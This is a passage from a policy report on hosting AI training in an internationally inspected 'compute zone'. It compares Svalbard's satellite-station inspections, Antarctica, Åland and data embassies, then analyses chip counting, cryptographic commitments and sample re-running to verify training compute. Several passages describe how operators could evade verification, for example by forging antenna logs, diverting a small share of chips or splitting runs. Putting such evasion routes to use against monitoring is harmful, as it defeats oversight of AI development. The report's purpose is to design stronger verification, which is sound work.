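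The software then checks whether the satellite was above the horizon during the logged contact, and whether the antenna was pointing at it. Suppose a log shows an antenna following a weather satellite from 10:00 to 10:10. If the satellite was over the South Pacific at the time, the log is wrong. If the satellite was crossing the western sky while the dish was turning through the east, the antenna was probably serving something else. Nkom also compares the contacts with its list of permits, because an accurate log can still include a contact that Norway never approved.

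Nkom can use American data to check a Russian operator because it needs only the orbit of the satellite that the station has named, and other countries with tracking radars can measure that orbit too. The check would usually also detect an antenna following a secret satellite missing from the American catalogue, because the antenna's movement would not match the path of the satellite named in the log.

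A forged log is a more serious problem. An operator could calculate a permitted satellite's path from the same public data and log those angles while the dish pointed elsewhere. Sending the logs daily makes them harder to alter later but does not prove that they were true when written. Nkom claims only that the comparison makes it probable that the antenna pointed in the logged direction. To be more certain, Nkom would need its own sensor on the dish, or a camera.

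Inspectors of AI training would have a harder job, because a training run has nothing that outsiders can track the way they can track a satellite's orbit. Most of the detailed records would come from the operator's own machines, so inspectors would need meters that the operator could not tamper with.

Nkom does not try to read the data. According to the consultation paper, stations pass it on encrypted to the satellite's owner, and Norway has no legal basis for demanding the keys. The ministry proposed to stop logging the commands sent to satellites, since an inspector could learn nothing from encrypted commands. Leaving the data unread probably makes the system easier for customers to accept. AI companies would likewise find it much easier to admit inspectors who measure their computing than inspectors who can read their model weights.

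### What the inspectors found in October 2025

Nkom and staff from the governor's office inspected six stations on Svalbard between 21 and 23 October 2025. Nkom had announced the visits on 2 October. That much notice hardly affects the logs, which Nkom already had, but would give an operator time to remove undeclared equipment from a building.

The inspectors began with two Russian-run stations in Barentsburg. The first provides telephone and data links through two fixed antennas pointed at a geostationary satellite. Fixed antennas produce no steering logs, so the inspectors could only look at them and at the equipment indoors. The second station belongs to Russia's Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute and has three antenna systems. Its logs agreed well with the satellites' orbits, and its declarations for April to September matched its permits. Nkom found no irregularities at either station.

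Nkom also found no violations at Ny-Ålesund, where German and French institutes operate a station under a Norwegian licence, or at two fixed installations owned by the Norwegian company Telenor. The only violations on Svalbard were at SvalSat, where records for July to September showed three cases in which antennas had contacted satellites without a valid permit. In November Nkom checked the logs of KSAT's Antarctic station remotely and found four more cases.

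KSAT had made similar mistakes before. Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2025) covers the previous round of inspections, in April 2025, which found two violations at SvalSat. One was a single contact with a satellite whose permit had expired, which KSAT corrected by reapplying. The other was two contacts with a satellite that had no permit. Bad weather on the mountain stopped the inspectors from reaching the Russian telephone station that month, so they did not see it until October.

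These results don't show that the Russian stations are more law-abiding than Norway's SvalSat, which has far more antennas and many more customers, and so more opportunities for mistakes. For the fixed antennas in Barentsburg, a clean result means little more than that the inspectors saw nothing wrong on the day. But Nkom published violations by a Norwegian company with a state agency among its owners, which is some evidence that the regulator does not use the rules only against foreigners.

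Perhaps most encouragingly, the Russian institute was sending its antenna logs every day to an agency of a NATO country while Russia was at war in Ukraine and relations with Norway were very poor. The institute needs Norway's permission to run the station, and the logs reveal little that Norway could not work out by watching the antennas. A compute zone that asked for similarly limited information might keep its tenants' cooperation through a political crisis.

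### When is data military?

The inspection method can establish which satellite a station contacted, but the rules also depend on what the satellite and its data are for. In the consultation paper, the ministry deliberately based the rules on a satellite's function rather than its owner. An air force's weather satellite may therefore use Svalbard, but a private company's satellite may not if its functions are specifically military. The ministry also avoided copying the treaty's terms into the regulation, because it did not want routine permit decisions to become interpretations of the treaty and wanted the rules to be slightly stricter than the treaty might require.

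It is less clear how strict the rule on data use is. The Norwegian Government's 2024 white paper says the regulation forbids a download if the data "in whole or in part" becomes available for military purposes. Nkom's 2026 report describes a narrower ban, which applies if the data is available only for military purposes or if the aim is essentially to use it militarily. Nkom's report on the April 2025 inspections uses the same wording.

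If a company sells satellite images to farmers, newspapers and one navy, the white paper's version of the rule would forbid the download because part of the data goes to the navy. Nkom's version would allow it, since the navy is one customer among many. Both documents cite the 2017 regulation, and neither mentions an amendment. The white paper may have paraphrased the rule loosely, or the rule may have changed before Nkom described it. Either way, a foreign government that read only the white paper would expect much stricter control than Nkom now describes.

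The 2015 draft instead required stations to download only data that would be available to everyone, either free or on commercial terms. The ministry reasoned that data has special military value when one user has it exclusively. It knew that armed forces often plan operations with public data, but thought the link between such data and any particular military use was too loose for the download to count as military. Nkom could set a deadline for releasing the data, so that nobody could exploit a few hours' head start, and could exempt researchers who wanted to publish their own results first.

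This rule is a clever way to avoid judging intentions, because inspectors can check whether an image is on sale much more easily than they can discover what a buyer means to do with it. In a compute zone, the same rule would require companies to offer every model trained there to customers from all the parties, so that no army could have exclusive use of one. But it would also spread the most capable models to every army that could pay, and it would not address models that are dangerous whoever uses them. If "available" meant releasing the model weights, nobody could later withdraw a model that turned out to be harmful.

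A rule based on purpose is also weak because purposes can change after the inspection. An image downloaded to estimate a wheat harvest can later help to choose a military target, and the antenna log will look the same. The owner may not know about the new use if the army buys the image through a civilian dealer. The same problem would arise with an AI model once its weights had left a compute zone.

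### Disputed satellites

Norway has applied the rules to its allies. In 2022 it refused to let an American and a Turkish satellite use SvalSat because of their military purposes, as *US, Turkish satellites denied access to Norway's Svalbard station over military purposes* reported. Both countries belong to NATO, so the refusals were unlikely to be a cover for excluding rivals. Norway could also have cited them as evidence if Russia had accused it of opening Svalbard to Western armed forces.

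Permits for Chinese satellites have been more controversial. According to Defence24's *NATO defence contractor will service Chinese military satellites*, KSAT has permission to serve 42 satellites owned by Chang Guang Satellite Technology. The government of Jilin province founded the company in 2014 with a state research institute that works for China's military. The United States, the EU and others have imposed sanctions on Chang Guang, and the US government accuses it of supplying Russia's defence industry. John Strand, a Danish telecommunications consultant, said it was "absurd" for KSAT even to apply, and accused KSAT of seeking permission to run Chinese spy satellites.

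Under Norway's rules, whether a satellite qualifies depends on its function and the use of its data. One whose images are sold to the public could qualify even if its owner also works for the military. The permits may therefore be lawful but unwise. Strand dates KSAT's application to 2023, about eighteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a company's customers can change a lot in three years. Regular reviews of existing permits would help, though Norway would still depend heavily on information from the satellites' owners.

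The treaty's equal-treatment provision gives limited help to Chang Guang, the Chinese company, because the company operating on Svalbard and applying for the permits is KSAT, which is Norwegian. If Norway refused the permits, Chang Guang would have to argue that buying a service from a company on the islands is itself a commercial operation there. The same question would arise in a compute zone whenever a foreign customer rented chips from a local operator, so the zone's treaty should specify whether equal treatment covers customers as well as tenants.

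On 16 April 2026 Nkom threatened to fine KSAT for contacting five satellites illegally. Defence24, citing Newsweek, reports that this would be the second such fine in five months. KSAT said the case did not involve Chang Guang's satellites. Nobody has publicly identified the five, and it is unclear whether they include any from the October inspection. The threat shows that Nkom is prepared to punish the country's largest operator for missing permits, not just report on them. It does not indicate whether any of the five satellites did military work, because contact without a permit is illegal whatever the satellite is used for.

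### Who inspects the host

Other governments can read Nkom's reports, but they cannot repeat its checks because they do not have the logs. They also have no right to join its visits. The report on October 2025 does not name the satellites that SvalSat contacted without permits, or give the number of passes Nkom examined. A Russian official who suspected Norway of helping a NATO satellite would have to trust the Norwegian ministries that approved the permits and the Norwegian agency that enforced them.

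The 2015 draft kept an older rule under which Nkom could let qualified researchers from treaty countries visit a station, subject to conditions it set. The ministry asked for opinions on whether to keep this rule. The companion draft for Antarctica goes much further, because observers appointed under the Antarctic Treaty may enter any installation there at any time, including KSAT's ground station. Norway could have refused foreign inspectors entry to KSAT's facilities on Svalbard.

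In September 2026, Bouffard, who teaches Arctic security at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, proposed a registry of technical infrastructure that would extend equal inspection beyond the satellite stations. He believes that Russia is already preparing to seize Svalbard if the need arises, and that the treaty is becoming easier for adversaries to exploit because only Norway's administration enforces it. He also recalls a warning from Willy Østreng, a former director of the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, that changing the treaty could undo decades of work. Norway could probably create the registry under its own law, as it did with the satellite rules, without changing the treaty.

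A registry could cover equipment that the satellite rules do not, such as radars, underwater sensors or a server hall with no antenna. Experience with the satellite stations suggests that foreign operators would accept this if the inspectors' demands were modest and applied to Norwegians too. But a server hall would be much harder to check than an antenna, and registering one as "research computing" would reveal very little.

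Norway could make its inspections more convincing by inviting a foreign observer on each visit and giving that person the logs. It rejected permanent Soviet inspectors in the 1960s because it feared for its sovereignty, and it might refuse observers for the same reason. The founders of a compute zone could avoid this problem by giving every party the right to send an observer and analyze the records itself before the host takes control. The host would still decide whether to shut down an operator, but the other parties could also detect problems.

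## Other territories with shared, limited or inspected sovereignty

Norway governs Svalbard and also checks whether satellite operators there obey its rules, so other states have to trust its inspectors. Governments have divided these roles differently elsewhere. Rivals inspect one another in Antarctica, foreign powers jointly governed the New Hebrides and Tangier, and Finland governs the Åland Islands under a promise not to fortify them. A few states have also agreed or drafted special legal terms for data centres. Comparing these cases with Spitsbergen helps show which parts of the 1920 treaty matter most and what a compute zone would have to take from elsewhere.

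### Antarctica without an agreed owner

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) recounts that President Eisenhower invited the twelve countries that had done research there in 1957 and 1958 to negotiate. They signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961.

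The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty set the question of sovereignty aside. Under Article IV, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). Russia can therefore run its Molodezhnaya station on a coast Australia claims without accepting that claim, and Australia can tolerate the station without giving the claim up. In practice, each country applies its own law at its own stations. The pre-war talks on Spitsbergen also started from land without an owner, but they stalled over a joint government, which the Antarctic Treaty avoids creating.

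A compute zone could not easily do without a government, unlike a research station that brings its own fuel and generators and sits far from its neighbours. A large data centre needs a power grid, police, land titles and courts. Somebody has to provide these, which is a good reason to prefer a single host, as on Spitsbergen.

Any member of the United Nations can join the Antarctic Treaty, but it gets no vote until it has done substantial research on the continent. For 2024, NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* lists 29 voting states, known as consultative parties, and 28 non-voting ones. The consultative parties meet regularly and decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Svalbard has no comparable body, as The Arctic Institute's *Towards a Svalbard Convention on Scientific Research* (2025) points out. Its author, a retired Indian naval officer, wants to create one for research on the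 islands but expects Norway to resist it as an encroachment on Norwegian sovereignty.

The military limits in Antarctica are stricter than on Svalbard. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of nuclear waste. Soldiers may still support research if their government reports them in advance. According to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, the seven claimants insisted on these bans because they feared attacks on their homelands from territory they claimed but could not administer.

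Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty provides the inspection right that the Spitsbergen Treaty lacks. Each consultative party may appoint observers, who can enter any station at any time and examine its buildings and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. They may also inspect from the air. Each party holds this right individually, so it can inspect a rival's station without a vote, permission or evidence of wrongdoing. Antarctic inspections are also routine, so they do not imply an accusation the way a challenge inspection does.

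When the Soviet Union agreed to inspection in Antarctica, it was resisting on-site inspection of its national facilities in other negotiations. Press and McGee think its consent set a precedent for the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had little to hide in Antarctica, so it could accept inspection there more easily than at home. States that distrust each other over AI might similarly accept inspectors in a new zone before they accept them at their existing data centres.

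### How often inspectors visit and what they find

States seldom use their right to inspect under the Antarctic Treaty. The United States carried out its fifteenth inspection in February 2020, according to HSToday, or about one every four years since the treaty came into force. Australia has inspected on 12 occasions since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. Each tour covers only a few places. The Americans visited an Italian, a South Korean and a Chinese site in 2020, and an Australian team visited six stations in the same season. Thirty nations were then running 76 stations, 40 of them all year round, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. At a rate of six different stations a year, each station would be inspected about once in 13 years.

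Inspections are also unevenly spread across states and stations. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) shows that from 1998 to 2015 Britain and the United States took part in five inspections each and Australia in four, while nine of the 29 consultative parties took part in none. It also lists stations that nobody had inspected since 1998. Inspectors had last visited France's Dumont d'Urville and Russia's Mirny in 1994 and Argentina's Belgrano II in 1982. They had never visited Russia's Progress, which opened in 1989 and operates all year.

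The main obstacle to inspecting Antarctic stations is transport. The American team travelled on a Coast Guard icebreaker in 2020, and Australia used military and civilian aircraft and its own ice runway. A state without such equipment has the same right to inspect but little ability to do so. Some governments share the cost by inspecting together. In 2012 the United States and Russia jointly inspected an Indian station and a Chinese one, which suggests that rival powers can inspect together when neither is inspecting the other.

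Distance would matter much less in a compute zone, where inspectors could live beside the data centres and visit every week. Lack of expertise might be the bigger obstacle for poorer states, which could be entitled to send an observer but have nobody who understands how a training cluster works. The zone would therefore need to train and pay inspectors from a common budget.

The reports from Antarctica are mostly reassuring. Australia's team found "a high level of compliance" in 2020 and was welcomed everywhere, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*. The team made the first ground inspection since 1983 of Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, which Australians had inspected from the air in 2010. It also visited a station that Belarus was building. Belarus had to admit the Australian inspectors but had no right to inspect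 Australia's stations, because it had no vote in the treaty meetings.

Such findings are weaker evidence than they look. Inspectors usually announce their visits for safety reasons, although the treaty lets them arrive unannounced and the United States wants to keep that option. They have also shifted their attention from weapons to the environment, especially since the parties adopted an environmental protocol in 1991. The voluntary *Antarctic Inspection Checklists* cover permanent stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste dumps. The 2017 report suggests including people who understand law, fuel tanks, sewage, first aid and historic buildings, but does not mention experience with military equipment. Press and McGee acknowledge, without taking a side, that critics doubt such teams could recognise dual-use technology.

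An inspection report contains only the opinion of the state that sent the team, and its recommendations do not bind anyone. Most of the governments that contributed to the 2017 report wanted some way to follow up on inspections, and Britain and France suggested asking the inspected state to report on its progress after two or three years. France also pointed out that the consultative parties had never used their power to send inspectors collectively.

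Russia and China have admitted inspectors from rival states to their Antarctic stations for decades, and no government has had to make an accusation first. It is hard to know how far these inspections have kept Antarctica peaceful, because few states have had much reason to put weapons there. AI developers would have a stronger motive to hide things, and they would object to an unlimited right of entry because it might expose their model weights. A compute zone could keep the rule that every party may inspect without giving a reason, but it would have to limit what inspectors can see and oblige the host to act on what they find.

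### Joint government in the New Hebrides and Tangier

In 1906 Britain and France agreed to rule the New Hebrides, a group of Pacific islands, as a condominium, an arrangement that inspired the pre-war plans for Spitsbergen. Each power had its own resident commissioner, police and schools, and a Joint Court had a British judge, a French judge and a president appointed by the king of Spain. British and French nationals had equal rights, and other foreigners had to choose between British and French law. Most islanders had neither nationality and for decades had almost no say in the government. Britain and France promised not to fortify the islands, but the United States built a large base there during the Second World War. Nobody inspected the islands on behalf of other states, though the British and French administrations could watch each other.

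The condominium lasted 74 years, until the islands became independent as Vanuatu in 1980. The Norwegian Government mentions the later criticism of it when explaining why Norway's own pre-war plans failed. The arrangement was wasteful because the two powers duplicated so many services, but it lasted long enough to show that joint rule is possible. Britain and France were friendly for most of that time, which would not be true of the United States and China if they ran a joint site. If a compute zone had two legal systems and companies could choose between them, most would probably choose the one with lighter limits on training.

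Britain, France and Spain signed a statute in December 1923 that made Tangier, a Moroccan port on the Strait of Gibraltar, an international zone. The Sultan of Morocco remained sovereign in name, and his representative was responsible for Moroccan residents. An international assembly passed the laws, a committee of foreign consuls could veto them, and a Mixed Court with European judges heard cases involving foreigners. The powers had equal trading rights, and the statute made the zone neutral and barred military bases. Italy objected to its exclusion and obtained a larger role in 1928.

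Tangier's neutrality depended on states being willing to defend it. Spanish troops occupied the zone on 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris, and Spain controlled it until October 1945. The powers then restored international government, which ended after Morocco became independent in 1956. While the zone lasted, low taxes and light regulation attracted banks and smugglers. The consuls lived in the city and supervised its government, so they were in effect permanent inspectors, but they could do nothing when one of the supervising states sent in its army.

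Joint rule ended in both places when the local population gained independence, so its administrative faults were not the only cause. An agreement to host a compute zone on inhabited land may not last if residents think outsiders have taken control of their territory, even if foreign governments regard the agreement as fair.

### Åland and the British bases on Cyprus

The Åland Islands lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland, and most of their people speak Swedish. The islanders wanted to join Sweden after Finland became independent, but in 1921 the League of Nations recognised Finland's sovereignty and required guarantees for the islanders' language and self-government. That October, ten states signed a convention that made the islands neutral and renewed an 1856 ban on fortifying them. Finland may send in some forces in exceptional circumstances and may defend the islands against attack.

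Like Spitsbergen, Åland belongs to one state that has limited the territory's military use by treaty, and both arrangements are still in force. Unlike Spitsbergen, Åland does not offer equal access. People generally need a regional form of citizenship to own land there or vote for its parliament, and even Finns from the mainland normally have to live on Åland for five years to get it. Equal access is therefore not essential to keeping a territory demilitarised. It served a different purpose on Spitsbergen, where foreign companies already had mines that their governments wanted to protect.

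Åland also offers an inspection model that suits a sovereign host better than Antarctica's. The Soviet Union had not signed the 1921 convention, but a separate agreement with Finland in 1940 allowed it a consulate on the islands. Besides ordinary consular work, the consul could check that Åland remained demilitarised. If he suspected a breach, he could report it to the Finnish authorities, and an official appointed by Finland would investigate with him. Russia inherited the consulate, and some Finns have called for it to close since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland kept the islands demilitarised after it joined NATO in 2023.

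Norway allowed the Soviet Union only a single inspection of a satellite station and a representative at Longyearbyen's airport. On Åland, Finland gave the Soviet Union a permanent right to observe and to take part in an investigation, but it did so under great pressure, months after losing a war to the Soviets. A compute zone could offer every party the same right. Joint investigations would leave the host in charge of its territory but make it harder for the host to ignore a complaint. However, a forbidden training run would be much harder for one consul to detect than barracks and gun emplacements on islands with about 30,000 people.

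When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept sovereignty over two areas, Akrotiri and Dhekelia, which together cover about 3 per cent of the island. Cypriots live and farm there, but Britain undertook not to develop the areas for non-military purposes. It uses them for airfields, troops and signals intelligence, and has launched air strikes from them against the Houthis in Yemen. Cyprus has no general right to inspect them.

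These bases became a model for Greenland in January 2026. Harding reported in *Cyprus-style deal for US airbases in Greenland could solve annexation row* that President Trump, who had threatened to annex the island, was offered sovereign American bases there. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced the "framework of a future deal" without calling it a transfer of sovereignty. The United States could already operate bases in Greenland under a 1951 agreement with Denmark, which left the land Danish. Sovereignty over the bases would mainly have made the American presence more secure if a Danish or Greenlandic government later wanted to end it.

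An AI power might want the same security for its chips. If the United States and China each held a sovereign plot in a compute zone, neither would have to fear that the host would seize its cluster. But the host would lose the power to enforce limits on training inside the plots, and each rival would need the other's consent to inspect the other's plot, so the arrangement would provide little more assurance than if each kept its data centre at home.

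### A server room with an embassy's protection

Estonia has obtained some of the same protection without owning any land. After cyberattacks disabled banks and government websites in 2007, it looked for a safe place abroad to keep copies of its essential records. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement to store them in a data centre in Luxembourg. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the Luxembourg parliament's bill on the agreement, includes the full text. Luxembourg remains sovereign and leases the space to Estonia. The facility is known as a data embassy, but Luxembourg's government insisted that it is not legally an embassy because the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not cover it.

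The agreement gives immunities to the room, the equipment and the data, but not to people. Luxembourg officials may enter only with Estonia's approval, which the agreement presumes in a fire or similar emergency. Courts cannot seize the servers or search the records, and Estonia may encrypt its communications. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own. Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may return the equipment only to Estonia's representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, perhaps because another country has occupied Estonia, it must keep the equipment safe until a lawful representative appears.

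Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg was in use by June 2019 (Euronews, 2019), and Monaco set up its own there in 2021. The law professor Mando Rachovitsa argues that such agreements let a state exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Estonia's experience supports this argument for backups held by a close ally. Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg has no obvious reason to see a copy of Estonia's land registry as a threat.

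The agreement protects the guest, Estonia, from its host, Luxembourg, which is the reverse of shared inspection. Estonia may not use the room for anything outside its agreed purpose, but Luxembourg cannot enter to check without Estonia's permission. If Estonia were secretly training an AI model there, Luxembourg might notice the electricity use but could not examine the servers unless Estonia agreed. It could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would bind both states. If either state refused to appoint an arbitrator, the president of the International Court of Justice could do so.

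The founders of a compute zone could adopt parts of this agreement without the rest. Immunity from seizure, which would have protected Russian property on Svalbard from Naftogaz, does not require a ban on entry. A treaty could grant this immunity to a tenant's chips while requiring the tenant to admit inspectors. It could also copy the arbitration clause, which solves a problem the Spitsbergen Treaty left open.

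### Foreign law inside a data centre

Other governments want to attract business by letting foreign law apply in data centres on their territory. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, the host gets investment, and companies can assure customers and regulators at home that familiar rules still protect their data. Bahrain passed a law of this kind in 2018. Saudi Arabia published a broader proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025.

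CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes the three kinds of hub in the Saudi draft. In a private hub, a foreign government would store its own data under its own law, with immunities for the site and staff. In an extended hub, a company could operate under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A Saudi company would run a virtual hub, but the law of its customers' country would govern their data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce orders from that country's courts. The Saudi cabinet could end these arrangements to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations with a guest state broke down. The draft mentions AI only in its title.

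The law still seems to be a draft. Nighat Nighat's essay *Data embassies*, in Internet Policy Review, described it as one on 27 August 2026, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) doesn't include it in a table of new Saudi rules and proposals. India and the United Arab Emirates agreed in January 2026 to explore data embassies in each other's territory, but EnterpriseAM's *How it works* reported in May 2026 that they still had to settle jurisdiction, access rights and dispute resolution.

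Saudi Arabia may have had a second motive for the law. Analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that it could help the kingdom obtain advanced AI chips that American export controls might otherwise have kept out. The United States then dropped the controls, and Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 chips to the Saudi state investment fund before the law passed. The American decision evidently mattered more than the legal status of the buildings. Similarly, the host of a compute zone could promise equal access to its land, but not to chips that another government controls.

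Foreign law also gives incomplete protection against other states. The US Cloud Act lets American officials obtain data held abroad, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about it, according to TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out of its reach* (2026). Washington could therefore order an American company running a data centre in Riyadh for a third country to hand over data held there. Nighat criticises the Saudi plans for relying on American chips, cloud services and software, and warns that countries may be buying the appearance of sovereignty.

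Legal status does not stop an attack either. On 1 March 2026 drones struck three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The host of a compute zone would need air defences or guarantees from powerful states, and a treaty that demilitarised the zone would have to permit any air defences.

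### The cases compared

Spitsbergen and Åland each have one sovereign and clear military limits, and both settlements have outlasted the joint governments of the New Hebrides and Tangier. Equal access on Spitsbergen seems to have been a concession to win foreign consent rather than a condition of peace. A compute zone would have to model its inspection right on Antarctica's or Åland's and its binding arbitration on an agreement like Estonia's. None of the cases combines a sovereign host, equal access for business and a right for all parties to inspect.

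Eight cases, including Spitsbergen, are too few to show which design works best, and they are not independent. The planners of joint rule on Spitsbergen copied the New Hebrides, and later data embassies copied Estonia's. The selection also favours arrangements that lasted. Danzig's status as a free city under League of Nations protection ended when Germany invaded Poland in 1939, and the powers never managed to appoint a governor for the Free Territory of Trieste after 1945. Including more such failures would make international territories look riskier. Most importantly, none of the eight has contained an industry that rival great powers considered essential to their security.

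| Case | Sovereignty | Access | Military limits | Inspection | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitsbergen (1920, in force) | Norway | Equal for all parties' nationals in listed activities | No naval bases, fortifications or warlike use | Norway only | No general procedure; diplomacy and Norwegian courts |
| Antarctica (1959, in force) | Claims set aside | Research open to all parties; no mining | Peaceful use only; no bases or weapons tests | Any consultative party, at any time | Negotiation; International Court of Justice if all sides agree |
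| New Hebrides (1906–1980) | Britain and France jointly | Equal for British and French nationals; other foreigners chose one legal system | No fortifications | No outside inspectors | Joint Court with a neutral president |
| Tangier (1923–1956) | Sultan of Morocco, in name | Equal trading rights for the powers | Neutral; no military bases | Supervision by foreign consuls | Mixed Court |
| Åland (1921, in force) | Finland, with local self-government | Land and local votes mainly for regional citizens | Neutral and unfortified; limited Finnish forces | Russian consul, under the 1940 agreement | Joint investigation of Russian complaints |
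| Cyprus bases (1960, in force) | Britain | British forces; Cypriot residents and farmers | None; built for military use | No general right for Cyprus | Negotiation, then a tribunal |
| Estonian data embassy (2017, in use) | Luxembourg | Estonia only | No specific military clause; agreed purpose only | Only with Estonia's consent | Binding arbitration |
| Saudi data hubs (2025 draft) | Saudi Arabia, with foreign law inside | Foreign governments and approved companies | Peaceful purposes, as a stated aim | No shared inspection | Foreign courts for data; Saudi cabinet can end the arrangement |

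## Technical studies of how data centres could be inspected

An inspector who walks through an AI data centre cannot see whether the chips are training a permitted model, training a forbidden one or answering customers' questions, because the cabinets look the same in each case. By contrast, Norway can compare an antenna log with a satellite's orbit, and an observer in Antarctica can open a shed and look for weapons.

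Inspectors in a compute zone would have to count the chips and determine what they are doing and whether the work stays within the agreed limits, without learning how a company trains its models or obtaining the weights.

### How much a chip count can settle

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rated speed for Nvidia's H100, 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The site then performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run uses 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about enough for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example.

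Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for MIRI that sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The site would pass that limit in about seven hours, so inspectors who count its chips can tell that the operator could break the limit overnight, but not whether it has. An operator that diverted only 1 per cent of the chips to a forbidden run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

Electricity meters would not reveal that chips had been diverted, because the chips would be using power anyway. Meters would be better at detecting extra chips, but only in large numbers. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with its share of the servers and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs around 140 megawatts. Another thousand chips would add 1.4 megawatts, which could be mistaken for extra cooling on a warm day.

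The total also depends on how inspectors count operations. Chips work faster when they use fewer digits for each number, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s doing this at 50 per cent use would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days instead of the 18 estimated earlier. The draft agreement counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that an operator cannot lower its total by switching formats. An operator could also split one long run into several short ones, so inspectors would have to follow a model from one run to the next and add up the totals.

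Counting chips is more useful when the limit on training compute is high. If a zone allowed runs of up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenant with 10,000 chips would need two and a half years to reach the limit, so inspectors could mostly leave it alone. They would have to continuously monitor a tenant with 100,000 chips.

### Proving what the chips did

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), gives the fullest account of how to check the use of chips. They chose pessimistic assumptions, such as that companies will be able to spread training across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after up to five years of serious effort.

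The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. A company can therefore hand over the string today and keep the file secret. If it reveals the file in three months, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that the company has not altered the file.

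The company and the inspectors would first check together that the data centre's chips and cables match the declared design. They would then install seals, cameras and other sensors that detect tampering but cannot read the computations, and set up a "digital perimeter", a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed.

During training, equipment inside the perimeter would continually produce cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the model. The inspectors would receive these commitments, and the company would keep the full records.

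Some recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted against outsiders while the chip works on it and lets the chip sign a statement of what code it is running. This would be quick to introduce, but everyone would have to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese inspectors would have to rely on the signature of an American product. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount.

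The alternative to adding verification features to AI chips is to put special-purpose verification hardware on the network cables. These devices would do far less than an AI chip, so older factories could make them, and rival states could inspect them or even build them together. Harack and colleagues think such hardware might take as little as several months of focused work to design and deploy, compared with several years for new chip features. They acknowledge that its cost and difficulty at full scale are unknown.

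The devices could not record everything, because chips that work closely together exchange too much data. Harack and colleagues suggest recording what enters and leaves each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of such chips. Nvidia sells a 72-chip pod, and a site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,400 pods of that size.

The commitments show that records are unaltered, but someone still has to examine them. This would happen in a second, neutral data centre that both sides had built, inspected and secured. The company would send its encrypted records there, and the centre's computers would confirm that they matched the earlier commitments. The inspectors' software would then test the records, for instance by adding up the FLOP or looking for forbidden training data. The company could read the software beforehand, though not all of the test material, and the inspectors would see only the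 results. Afterwards the centre would delete the records in a way both sides could confirm.

### Re-running a sample

Records of what went into and came out of a pod don't prove that the pod did the declared work. Inspectors could check by repeating some of the work and comparing the results. Scher and colleagues list this method in their draft agreement. The neutral data centre would be a natural place to do it, because the company would have to supply the model weights.

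Inspectors would need few samples to detect misuse. If an operator misuses a share *p* of its computing, the chance that *n* random samples all look clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Hiding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ means misusing about 0.32 per cent. Inspectors who checked 930 samples would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If each sample were one minute of one pod's work, a single 72-chip pod could repeat all 930 in less than 16 hours.

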